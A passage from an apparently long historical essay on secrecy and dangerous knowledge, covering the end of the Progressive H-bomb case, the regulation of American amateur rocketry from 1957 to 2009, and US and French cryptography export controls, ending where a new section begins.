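UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that a spokesman said the letter had exposed all three concepts, and that other officials called it more accurate than Morland's article. These officials had a motive for saying so. Knoll had long suspected that the government would seek a face-saving way out before the appeals court could rule on the Act. But the journalist Robert Gillette also judged that the letter went far beyond any earlier public disclosure, though it gave few engineering details. The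 *Chicago Tribune* printed all of it on 18 September.

The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The case had cost the magazine at least $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry but announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone. Because the government had dropped its case, the judges never ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

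### What the lawsuit gave away

The lawsuit arguably disclosed more than the article did, although Knoll maintained that there were no secrets to disclose. Before March 1979, Morland was a layman with a theory, and a foreign weapons scientist who read it in a small political magazine would have had no way of knowing whether it was right. Then cabinet secretaries swore that it was dangerous, and officials told the court which parts mattered. The remark that Morland had got one concept wrong was also a hint.

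In April, physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own statements had in effect confirmed Morland's account. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

The suit also created new opponents for the government. Knoll describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the supposed secrets were not secret. Hansen's letter was about the case, and he would have had no reason to write it if the article had come out in the spring. Knoll admits that the editors expected a fight to bring them a far larger audience than their magazine could.

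Silence would also have had drawbacks. If Morland was right, the article would have helped a foreign government somewhat, and officials would have had to let it pass. They would have been conceding, too, that the Act did not bind the press. Still, the magazine had asked the department to check the article's accuracy, and the department's safest reply was to say, as Bradbury had, that the work was not its own and that it had no comment.

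### The best case for trying

Warren made the strongest argument for the injunction, and it did not depend on amateurs being able to build the weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. He worried that the article might help a "medium size nation" avoid blind alleys and build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon, by his count 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the concepts were not obvious. He thought a delay of some years could matter a great deal, while the magazine would lose little because it could make its whole political case without the technical passages. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongly granted injunction, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

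The point about blind alleys has historical support. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One of these papers reported a measurement showing that a particular material would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war on an alternative they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

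But in 1940 the few people who knew the result cooperated, and nobody announced that there was something to hide. In 1979 the information was scattered through libraries, the author wanted to publish, and the government had to describe the secret in court to defend it. An injunction was a poor tool in those conditions, even if Warren was right about the danger. Nobody can say whether the disclosures sped up any country's programme, since governments that build such weapons do not disclose which sources they used.

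### Secrecy or scarcity

The Pennsylvania group, the Livermore trio, Phillips, Morland and Hansen all made some progress with public information, though nobody can say how well their designs would have worked. None of them had a weapon or was any closer to having one at the end, almost certainly because they lacked fissile material. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, but also supports protecting design information.

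Both views can be correct, because a group's overall chance of building a weapon is its chance of getting enough fissile material multiplied by its chance of turning that material into a working weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first chance is one in 1,000 and the second is 10%. The overall chance is then one in 10,000. If published information raises the 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises to one in 2,000, which is five times higher but still small. If tighter guarding then makes the material ten times harder to get, the overall chance falls to one in 20,000, half the original figure, even though the group still has the published information.

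Secrecy about design is therefore a second line of defence, which matters most if protection of the nuclear material fails. Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer, argued in the 1970s that terrorists with stolen material would settle for a much smaller explosion than an army wants. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, also thought that a terrorist group could succeed if it had great technical skill and "a lot of resources". Taylor wanted the material better protected, and Phillips wrote his paper to support that proposal.

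Secrecy did help keep the material scarce. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium, and they complied without a lawsuit. Under rules issued in 1998, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must personally decide whether to treat privately produced information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. Unlike a magazine writer, a company with a new enrichment process may have a way around that scarcity.

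Nuclear hobbyists kept working openly after 1979. Hansen obtained documents through freedom of information requests and did not need the radioactive samples that got some later hobbyists into trouble. He published a history of American nuclear weapons in 1988 and built the largest private collection of unclassified documents on the subject, which went to the National Security Archive after his death in 2003.

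## American amateur rocketry, from bans to safety codes, 1957 to 2009

A teenager could build a rocket in a garage, whereas only governments could build the weapons that Hansen studied. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, thousands of young Americans took up rocketry, "with or without parental permission", as Brown wrote in *Popular Mechanics* in September 1958. In Texas, a home-made rocket blew up and permanently disfigured its 14-year-old builder. Two youngsters in New England nearly died of burns when an apparently dead rocket reignited.

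Connecticut banned amateur rocketry. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that drafts safety codes for fire officials, urged laws across the country. Elsewhere, states and towns applied their own rules on fireworks and explosives, so a young builder's legal position depended on where he lived.

Professional rocket engineers were wary too. The American Rocket Society, founded by amateurs, had become a professional body and was "flatly opposed" to amateur rocketry, according to Science and Mechanics' *How and Where to Fire Rockets Safely* (1958). Some of its members helped teenagers anyway. Under a directive from the Secretary of Defense, one member, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Parkin of the Army Corps of Engineers, designed a test stand for high-school students in Virginia and worked with their teachers. Rockets from this programme, launched from Army land, reached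 4,000 feet. At Fort Sill in Oklahoma, Army experts supervised a school science club whose rocket reached 5,200 feet. The US Army already had missiles, so unlike the German army in 1932, it did not need to recruit the hobbyists or swear them to secrecy.

### How many people were hurt

Writers at the time described individual accidents but gave no totals. The only overall rate comes from Time's *Hobbies*, a mid-1960s report on a national rocket contest. It cites an estimate by the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), the main hobbyist organisation, that eight years earlier home-made rockets were killing or maiming one in seven of the young people and other laymen who tried to build them.

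The magazine did not explain how the association arrived at its one-in-seven figure, which is hard to believe. Nobody knew how many people were building rockets, so nobody could have calculated a rate. If there were 10,000 builders, one in seven would mean about 1,400 people dead or maimed, and newspapers would surely have reported them. The association was also promoting an alternative to home-made rockets, which gave it a reason to believe the worst about them. The true rate was probably much lower, though still high enough to alarm parents and fire marshals.

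According to Brown, the Reaction Research Society, a California club of mostly teenage members, had tested or flown more than 300 rockets in 15 years without an accident. It had a 40-acre desert site, a concrete blockhouse, trenches for spectators and a strict firing procedure. Few other teenagers had any of these protections. Robert Truax, who had visited the British rocketeers in 1938 and now worked for the Defense Department, thought the club's precautions adequate but wanted amateurs to have safer rockets, so he designed one that ran on steam.

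### A safer product

Small factory-made motors caught on. The first for general sale appeared in 1957, the year the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine founded the National Association of Rocketry (NAR). Vern Estes built a machine to mass-produce motors for Model Missiles, a company Stine had helped start, according to the Museum of Flight. By the mid-1960s Estes had his own firm, the largest of five manufacturers, with sales of about $1.3 million a year. A motor cost as little as 25 cents.

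Stine also established the association's safety code. Members promised to use factory motors instead of mixing propellant, to fit parachutes, and to build from paper and wood so that an exploding motor would throw out "nothing but confetti", as an association official told *Time*. They also promised not to put explosive warheads on their rockets. The version in Estes' *Safety Code* (1970) included a promise not to fire at targets on the ground.

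Factory-made motors spared hobbyists the most dangerous step, mixing fuel and packing it into a tube, which had caused many of the worst injuries. A factory could do this under controlled conditions. Most teenagers lost little, since they mainly wanted to see a rocket fly, but some lost the chance to design their own motors. Mike Enzi, later a senator from Wyoming, had designed motors as a boy and had a local shop make them. Decades later, he recalled that this had led to "a lot of invention".

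Nobody had to censor instructions for building rockets. Lienhard describes a *Rocket Manual for Amateurs*, published in 1960, that covered the chemistry and mathematics in depth. Teenagers who wanted to build the whole rocket could still learn how, but the others had no reason to try once they could buy a cheap factory-made motor. The craze that followed Sputnik might have faded anyway, so factory-made motors may be only part of the reason fewer teenagers made their own motors.

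### Rules that hobbyists helped to write

Because the hobby was organised, officials also had people they could consult. When New Jersey regulated rocketry in 1963, it set up an advisory committee that included Stine, members of two amateur rocket clubs, a hobby-shop owner, a state education department official and the safety chief of an Army arsenal. Two more members came from Reaction Motors, the company that members of the American Rocket Society had founded. Officials then sent the draft rules to all explosives permit holders for comment.

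New Jersey Department of Labor & Industry's *Safety Regulation No. 24* (1963) created a licensing system that ordinary people could use, with one class of permit for factory motors and another for people who mixed their own propellant. Each permit cost a dollar a year, and holders had to be at least 21. People who wanted to mix propellant also had to show that they knew how to do it safely and follow a much longer set of rules. The regulation directed permit holders to ask their town about local restrictions before flying, so the rules could still differ from town to town.

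Connecticut took longer to accept amateur rocketry. Its legislature passed acts on the hobby in 1961 and 1963 and later repealed them. Brown had reported the state's ban in 1958, before either act, so it presumably began as an order by officials under older powers. The law that replaced the acts, as it stood in 2013 (Connecticut General Statutes, *Regulation of model rocketry*), requires a state commissioner to make "reasonable regulations" for rockets of almost every kind.

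The NFPA, which had called for national laws in 1958, eventually included hobbyists in writing its rocketry codes. The NAR and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, a second national group, are members and help draft the two codes, one for small rockets and one for large. The NAR's *Laws & Regulations* lists 46 states where these codes have the force of law unless a more specific rule overrides them. Some towns still require the fire marshal's approval, and California tests motors itself.

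Much of the enforcement comes from insurance. Landowners usually want cover before they lend a field, and the association's policy pays only if flyers follow the safety code and use certified motors. A member who brings a home-made motor could therefore lose the club its field, so other members have good reason to stop him. Buyers of large motors must be adults and hold a certificate, which only the two associations issue in the United States. Flyers need permission from the aviation authorities to launch large rockets in controlled airspace. As a result, a club and usually several officials know who is flying large rockets legally.

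This arrangement gives private clubs a good deal of power. The same two associations help write the codes, test the motors and certify the users. They also speak for the hobby in public, so they have an interest in finding it safe.

### The experimenters' complaint

People who kept making their own motors, usually called experimental or amateur rocketeers, thought Stine's movement had protected itself at their expense. The argument was still going when Mark Bundick, the association's president, complained in *NAR President Requests* (1999) that the press confused the two hobbies. He said that two incidents reported to him that year had been "neither safe or educated" and threatened model rocketry. He asked the experimenters how they proposed to make their activity safe and keep the public from confusing the two hobbies.

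An experimenter who also belonged to the association replied that he had grown up on Stine's "propaganda against 'basement bombers'". He pointed to established clubs that made their own propellant safely and asked model rocketeers not to "hang the Amateurs out to dry to save yourselves". A defender of the association answered that he worried about people who would never join such a club.

Both had a point. The Reaction Research Society's record does not suggest that experimenters as a group were reckless, and it was unfair to call them bombers. But a fire marshal in 1958 could not easily tell a careful experimenter from a careless one, whereas he could recognise a factory motor at a glance. Stine was also kinder to experimenters in practice than in his rhetoric, since the New Jersey committee he served on kept home-made motors legal.

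The experimenters kept working, mostly at remote sites. In PBS SoCal's *Peace, Love and Rockets*, the president of Friends of Amateur Rocketry, which has a test site in the Mojave Desert, recalls that Elon Musk arrived by helicopter and hired most of the group's mentors for his new company, SpaceX. The group holds a federal explosives permit and an airspace waiver, so the experimenters moved somewhere less populated but remained visible to the government.

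### The safety record and who supplies it

The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) says there have been more than 500 million flights since 1957. Its *Sport Rocket Safety Handout* (2014) stated that no flight of a sport rocket had ever killed anyone. In November 2015, a rocket struck a Boy Scout leader in the face at a launch he had helped organise in California, and he died of his injuries. As of 2017, a Californian club believed this was the only death in the hobby's history.

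The number of flights is a plausible estimate rather than a count. It works out at nearly nine million a year, or about six for each of the more than 1.5 million people who bought small motors in 2004, according to industry data. But the estimate is loose. In 2003 a hobbyist gave the total as "well over 250 million". If both numbers were accurate, people flew about as many rockets in the next eleven years as in the previous forty-six.

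The number of deaths depends on who is counted. The association's definition of sport rocketry excludes home-made motors, which caused most of the early injuries. In the 1999 argument, one participant observed that both camps tended to leave out people who got hurt while breaking the rules. The record is therefore good evidence that following the rules is safe, but weaker evidence of how many people follow them.

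Medical research provides a partial check on the hobby's safety. Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, in *Model rocket engine burn injuries*, found 18 burn injuries from model rocket sets and motors in a federal database of product injuries for 1975 to 1992. The true number was higher, because the database draws on a sample of hospitals. Children aged 11 to 15 were most at risk, often because they misused the product, and the doctors wanted stricter rules. Even so, one reported burn a year is low for such a popular hobby. Luck may also have helped. A quiz in the National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2018) includes a question about what to conclude when large rockets repeatedly land in the car park without hitting a car, with "We may be flirting with disaster" as one of the possible answers.

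### The dispute with the ATF

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal explosives law, had classed APCP, the usual propellant in large hobby motors, as an explosive from its first list in 1971. It exempted motors with no more than 62.5 grams of propellant, a limit that came from rules on toys. Enzi (2003), in *Consumer Rocket Motor Propellants*, told the Senate that the ATF had required no permits for hobby motors until 1997, when it began to regulate larger ones that crossed state lines. Hobbyists avoided the paperwork by buying motors from dealers at the launch site. The two rocketry associations sued the ATF in February 2000, more than a year before the attacks of September 2001.

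After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Homeland Security Act of 2002. From May 2003, anyone buying a larger rocket motor needed a federal permit, even within one state. A permit valid across state lines cost $100 and required fingerprints, a photograph and a background check. Owners also had to store the motors in approved containers, which many hobbyists expected to be harder than getting the permit.

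Small motors stayed exempt, but Gay reported in *Kids' rockets falling victim to security fears* that United Parcel Service stopped shipping rocket motors anyway. Moving teenagers from homemade to factory motors had been the main achievement of the previous forty years, and John Kallend, an engineering professor who used model rockets to teach children in Chicago, warned that without cheap factory motors teenagers would start making their own again.

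Enzi introduced a bill to exempt hobby motors, but Senators Frank Lautenberg and Charles Schumer blocked it. *Lautenberg, Schumer Join Forces to Stop Republican Attempts to Pass Legislation*, from Lautenberg's office, quoted him as saying that some of these rockets were really missiles that could carry explosives or biological or chemical weapons. The Justice Department had told the Senate that someone could turn one into a missile with a range of nearly five miles.

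In *Commerce in Explosives* (2006), the rule that confirmed the small-motor exemption, the ATF argued that large motors could power weapons launched from far enough away for the attacker to escape. It said that its tests supported the 62.5-gram limit, but it had classified many of the results, so hobbyists could not check them. It praised the clubs' safety rules but pointed out that they did not bind terrorists or felons who never joined a club. It also admitted a practical reason for the exemption: requiring permits for every buyer of small motors would have raised the number of permit holders from 8,000 to as many as 1.5 million, far more than it could inspect.

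Hobbyists replied that their rockets had no guidance, carried very little and were hard to launch unnoticed. A retired Navy captain told Gay that it was physically impossible to shoot down an airliner with one. This did not fully answer the ATF, which was mostly worried about stationary targets such as buildings and crowds. Enzi made the stronger objection that anyone could buy any number of small motors without a permit, which made little sense if the propellant was a dangerous explosive. The ATF could answer that many small motors do not make a long-range rocket, but that did not address its other worry, that someone might use the propellant in a bomb.

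The two sides also disagreed about how many hobbyists would leave. The NAR predicted that about 3,000 people would give up the hobby, and Tripoli expected to lose 40% of its members. The ATF thought the effect would be small because a club could hold one permit and one storage container for all its members. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, and these were forecasts rather than counts of people who left.

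The courts decided the case on much narrower grounds. Federal law defines an explosive as something whose main purpose is to "function by explosion". The ATF took this to include materials that burn much faster than ordinary fires, even if they do not detonate. On 10 February 2006 an appeals court ruled that the bureau had never explained what "much faster" meant. "Ten millimeters per second? A hundred? A thousand?" asked Edwards (2006), in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*. The judges said the ATF's explanation lacked "any coherence", but they left APCP on the list and gave the bureau another chance to justify its decision.

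The ATF set a burn-rate threshold and reached the same conclusion in October 2006. The associations produced evidence that the propellant could burn more slowly than the threshold. On 16 March 2009, in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the ATF had dismissed this evidence without giving a reason. He struck down the classification and wrote that doing so did not appear to pose "any serious threat to the public's health or safety". He left the bureau free to write a better rule or ask Congress for a new law. That July, the ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that nobody needed a federal permit for motors containing only APCP, although some igniters and other items still required one.

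The ATF was worried about the range and payload of large hobby rockets, but the law it was using regulated fuel by how it burned, so the judges did not examine whether such a rocket would make a useful weapon. If Congress wanted background checks for people who buy large rocket motors, it could have required them directly.

### What a motor contributes to a catastrophe

A motor only provides thrust. To kill many people, a rocket also needs a deadly enough payload and a way to deliver it to the right place. Even a V-2, which had guidance and a large warhead, killed few people where it landed. Hobby rockets carry far less and have no guidance.

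Lautenberg's mention of biological and chemical weapons does not change this much. Someone who had such a weapon in a usable form would already have done the hardest part, and controls on the weapon's ingredients would protect the public better than controls on rocket motors. Lautenberg may have agreed. After meeting his staff, the hobbyists' lobbyist reported that the senator was less concerned about a bomb or a delivered payload than about general "mayhem" (Kyte, 2003, *S.724 Status*). That is a reasonable worry about ordinary terrorism, and a background check is a reasonable response. But these amateurs had almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, with or without the permits and the Connecticut ban.

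Stine's reform had little bearing on deliberate harm either. It worked because hobbyists did not want to lose their eyes or fingers, so they had reason to choose the safer product. A promise not to carry a warhead would not stop someone planning an attack, and a factory motor might even help him, since it is more reliable than one he could make himself. But the switch to factory motors also made hobbyists depend on a small number of manufacturers and dealers, who could check their customers. People who mixed their own propellant had not needed these sellers. The federal government used them to screen buyers of large motors for almost six years, until Walton's ruling.

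## Cryptographers, export rules and published code, 1975 to 2026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long put it in the same category as tanks and missiles. From the 1970s, officials tried to apply that law to university researchers, a few private inventors and eventually an anti-nuclear campaigner who gave away an encryption program for home computers.

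### Why encryption counted as a weapon

During the Second World War the Allies read much of Germany's coded radio traffic, then kept this secret for nearly thirty years. The secrecy made sense because a government that learns its code is broken will change it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, inherited this outlook. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, anyone exporting military cryptography needed a licence, and the regulations covered technical information as well as machines.

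Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists the government's worries. Foreign states might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or discover that their existing ones were weak. Publication might also help them attack American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the war, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. But American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could leave them open to fraud and sabotage.

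Nobody on this list is an amateur attacking the public. The government was afraid of losing a source of intelligence.

Until the mid-1970s few people outside government did serious work on ciphers. In 1975 the US government published a proposed civilian standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the NSA had tested. The next year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. They had used no classified material, but according to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the technique as classified. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system based on similar ideas.

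### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography when a member, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

The institute went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the speakers. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Schneier (1996) wrote in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that the inventors' work had arguably done more for foreign cryptography than anything published in the two decades since.

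The government did have legal power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received such an order in the spring of 1978 for an encryption device. He could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed how it worked. The Patent Office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal.

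Carl Nicolai's group was closer to a hobbyist scene. Its members had invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, and planned to sell it for about $100. According to Time, the NSA offered them research contracts and then consultancies. They refused both, and a secrecy order followed.

NSA staff had disagreed about the order. According to the agency's history, quoted in a reader comment on the blog post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the research directorate nor the staff who protected American communications wanted the scrambler classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

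Both sets of inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cause. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. But it kept the power to impose secrecy orders, and some 5,915 were in force in 2020 on inventions of all kinds.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that export rules could not constitutionally require scientists to get permission before publishing their own cryptographic ideas. That left the NSA with a weak legal basis for blocking papers.

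### Voluntary review

Inman tried persuasion instead, warning publicly in 1979 that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its secrets. The following summer he told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that publishing the likely results of two proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and he offered to discuss having his agency fund them.

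The foundation paid for both projects anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit anything that might need classification and wait up to sixty days for an answer. MIT, Rivest's employer, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside colleagues.

A nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a general arrangement. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed voluntary review instead, with advice that nobody had to follow. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the NSA would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen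 by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

Davida was the only member to vote against it. He thought basic research was hard to separate from knowledge of real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, reaching agreement with the authors in both cases. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a sizeable share of authors must have taken part. NSA officials still worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and one expert agency to review their work.

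Inman came to think he had worried about the wrong thing. He said he should have asked how quickly the academics could make their systems available (quoted in Sean, 2015, *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*).

### PGP and the grand jury

By 1991 an ordinary personal computer could run strong encryption. That January a Senate bill included a statement that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, hurried to finish a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), before any such rule became law.

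Zimmermann gave the program to friends in June 1991, and one of them uploaded it to American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups. Copies soon spread abroad. Volunteers in the Netherlands, New Zealand and elsewhere helped write the next major version, which came out in 1992. Because they released it outside the United States, Americans could import it without breaking the export rules.

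Customs investigators visited Zimmermann in February 1993, and federal prosecutors took the matter to a grand jury in California. The maximum penalty for illegal arms exports was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. It was unclear whether giving a program to friends at home counted as exporting a munition if somebody else put it on a network that foreigners could reach. In January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the investigation without charging anyone or giving a reason.

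For nearly three years Zimmermann had paid lawyers and lived with the threat of prison. The investigation may have deterred other programmers, though that would have left little evidence. It did not slow the spread of PGP, which was already on computers the Customs Service could not reach, and the publicity brought it more users.

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the program's human-readable instructions, as a book designed for easy computer scanning. The export rules restricted disks, but officials had not applied them to books. In 1997 Zimmermann's company published a new version the same way. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages to produce a legally exported copy.

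### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a more ambitious plan for ordinary buyers, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into two halves and store at two agencies. Under this arrangement, officially called key escrow, police with legal authority to tap a call would collect both halves and decrypt it.

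Clipper was voluntary. The government hoped that its own purchases would make the chip cheap and common, and that criminals would buy it along with everyone else. Critics replied that criminals could choose other products, that foreigners would never buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and that the two stores of keys would tempt spies. In a 1994 *Time*/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the plan.

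That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a flaw. Before each call, the chip sent a block of data that police would need to find the right key. Blaze showed that a user could replace this data with a forgery that the other chip accepted, which kept the strong cipher but prevented police from finding the key. The government could have fixed the flaw, but the telephones had few other buyers, and it bought most of them itself. It had given up on the chip by 1996, although it pressed companies to adopt other forms of key recovery for a few more years.

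### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Three Americans went to court over whether the government could require a licence to publish code. The *Progressive* case had left open whether the First Amendment protected technical information.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which includes the printed source code of several ciphers. The department said he could. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

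The government had a reason for treating the disk and the book differently. Someone with the disk could have a working cipher in minutes, whereas someone with the book had to type in the code and find the mistakes. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in Washington. He held that the law barred courts from reviewing which items were munitions, and that the restriction was constitutional because it targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed. Karn appealed, but the rules changed before the appeals court reached the merits, and it sent the case back. Further changes in 2000 made the case moot.

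Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, a cipher he had devised. The State Department told him he needed a licence. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. When the government moved the rules to another department, she struck down the new version too.

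In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with Patel by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, though it did not hold that all software was speech. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or court review. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so the decision, though famous, is not binding. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. Bernstein continued his challenge until 2003, when Patel dismissed it after the government said it would not enforce the disputed rules against him.

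Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling still stands, but it left the government considerable room to regulate code. Because code also performs a function, the court said, a restriction could survive if it served an important interest and went no further than necessary. The judges sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed export rules, and no court later decided whether the old rules had been lawful.

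The lawsuits never produced a final judgment against the export controls. But officials who feared that the next judges would agree with Patel had good reason to relax the rules before another decision.

### Relaxation in America and France

The software industry had more influence than the three plaintiffs. In 1992 companies had won quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits (ones and zeros). In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build in key recovery within two years.

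The rules of January 2000 removed most of the remaining export controls on encryption. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one government review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after telling the government where it was. Sales to a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed illegal.

France went further than the United States by restricting the domestic use of encryption. A 1939 decree classed it as war material, and a 1990 law still required official authorisation for software that kept messages confidential. In 1996 the government offered to let people use encryption freely if they deposited their keys with an approved third party, much as Clipper would have required.

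France had the broadest encryption controls of any large Western democracy, but the scheme lasted less than three years. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said that the law severely restricted legitimate users without letting the authorities fight criminals effectively, which was its main purpose. That March his government raised the limit for unrestricted use from 40 bits to 128. A 2004 law let people use encryption freely, though suppliers still had to deal with the authorities over imports and exports.

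### What the delay cost

Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The American rules pushed some of this work abroad. Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two programmers in Australia, wrote a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which much of the web relies on. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, did their cryptographic work in Canada to avoid those rules.

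Export controls on encryption slowed its use in ordinary products, including those sold to Americans. Few companies wanted to write, test and support both a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export, so many sold the weak one everywhere or left encryption out. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls had reduced the supply of strong products at home. In *Stopping Science*, Banisar argues that this was deliberate, and that the agencies used export law to shape domestic policy. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced both versions, but Americans had to prove where they lived to download the strong one, and many used the export version instead.

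The export version was weak even for its time. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 idle workstations and a few larger computers to break one of its 40-bit keys in eight days. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machines 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years, and a 128-bit key would have taken many times the age of the universe.

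The overseas edition of Lotus Notes, an office e-mail system, used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 of the bits in a form the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only the other 40. Swedish government bodies and companies relied on the product, and many Swedish users were surprised to learn this in 1997.

Websites also kept supporting the old export ciphers after 2000 so that nobody with an old browser would lose access, and then most people forgot about them. In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed a flaw called FREAK. Someone able to interfere with a connection could make a modern browser and a website use an export-grade key, which by then cost about $100 in rented computing to break. More than a third of sites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable.

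Logjam, a similar attack disclosed two months later, affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites. In 2016 researchers found that about a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable to DROWN, an attack that exploited an even older protocol and worked best through that protocol's export ciphers. There is no public evidence that criminals used any of these flaws on a large scale. Programmers' mistakes and administrators' neglect contributed to the problem, but the weak ciphers were there because of export policy, and they still endangered the public fifteen years after the policy ended.

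### The agencies' case for delay

By the late 1990s the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) were arguing in public for limits on exported encryption, as Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes. The limits could work without stopping every programmer, because most foreign officials, companies and criminals used whatever encryption came with their computers. The agencies could keep reading their messages as long as that standard product was weak. Each year of delay in the spread of strong encryption preserved some intelligence and gave the NSA time to develop other methods.

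This is a serious argument, and outsiders cannot test it because the benefits are secret. Most members of the National Academies committee had security clearances and heard the classified case. They recommended relaxing the controls step by step while keeping some, which suggests they thought delay had value. They also concluded that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm. *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the NSA itself supported looser export rules in the late 1990s, and that its protective side worked quietly to secure domestic networks.

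The evidence from police was weaker than their warnings suggested. American courts reported that investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps in 2000, and that it never prevented them from obtaining the plain text. This probably understates the problem, since police may not bother to tap a line they expect to be unreadable. The FBI later overstated it, saying that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000.

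### Hiding a plot and carrying one out

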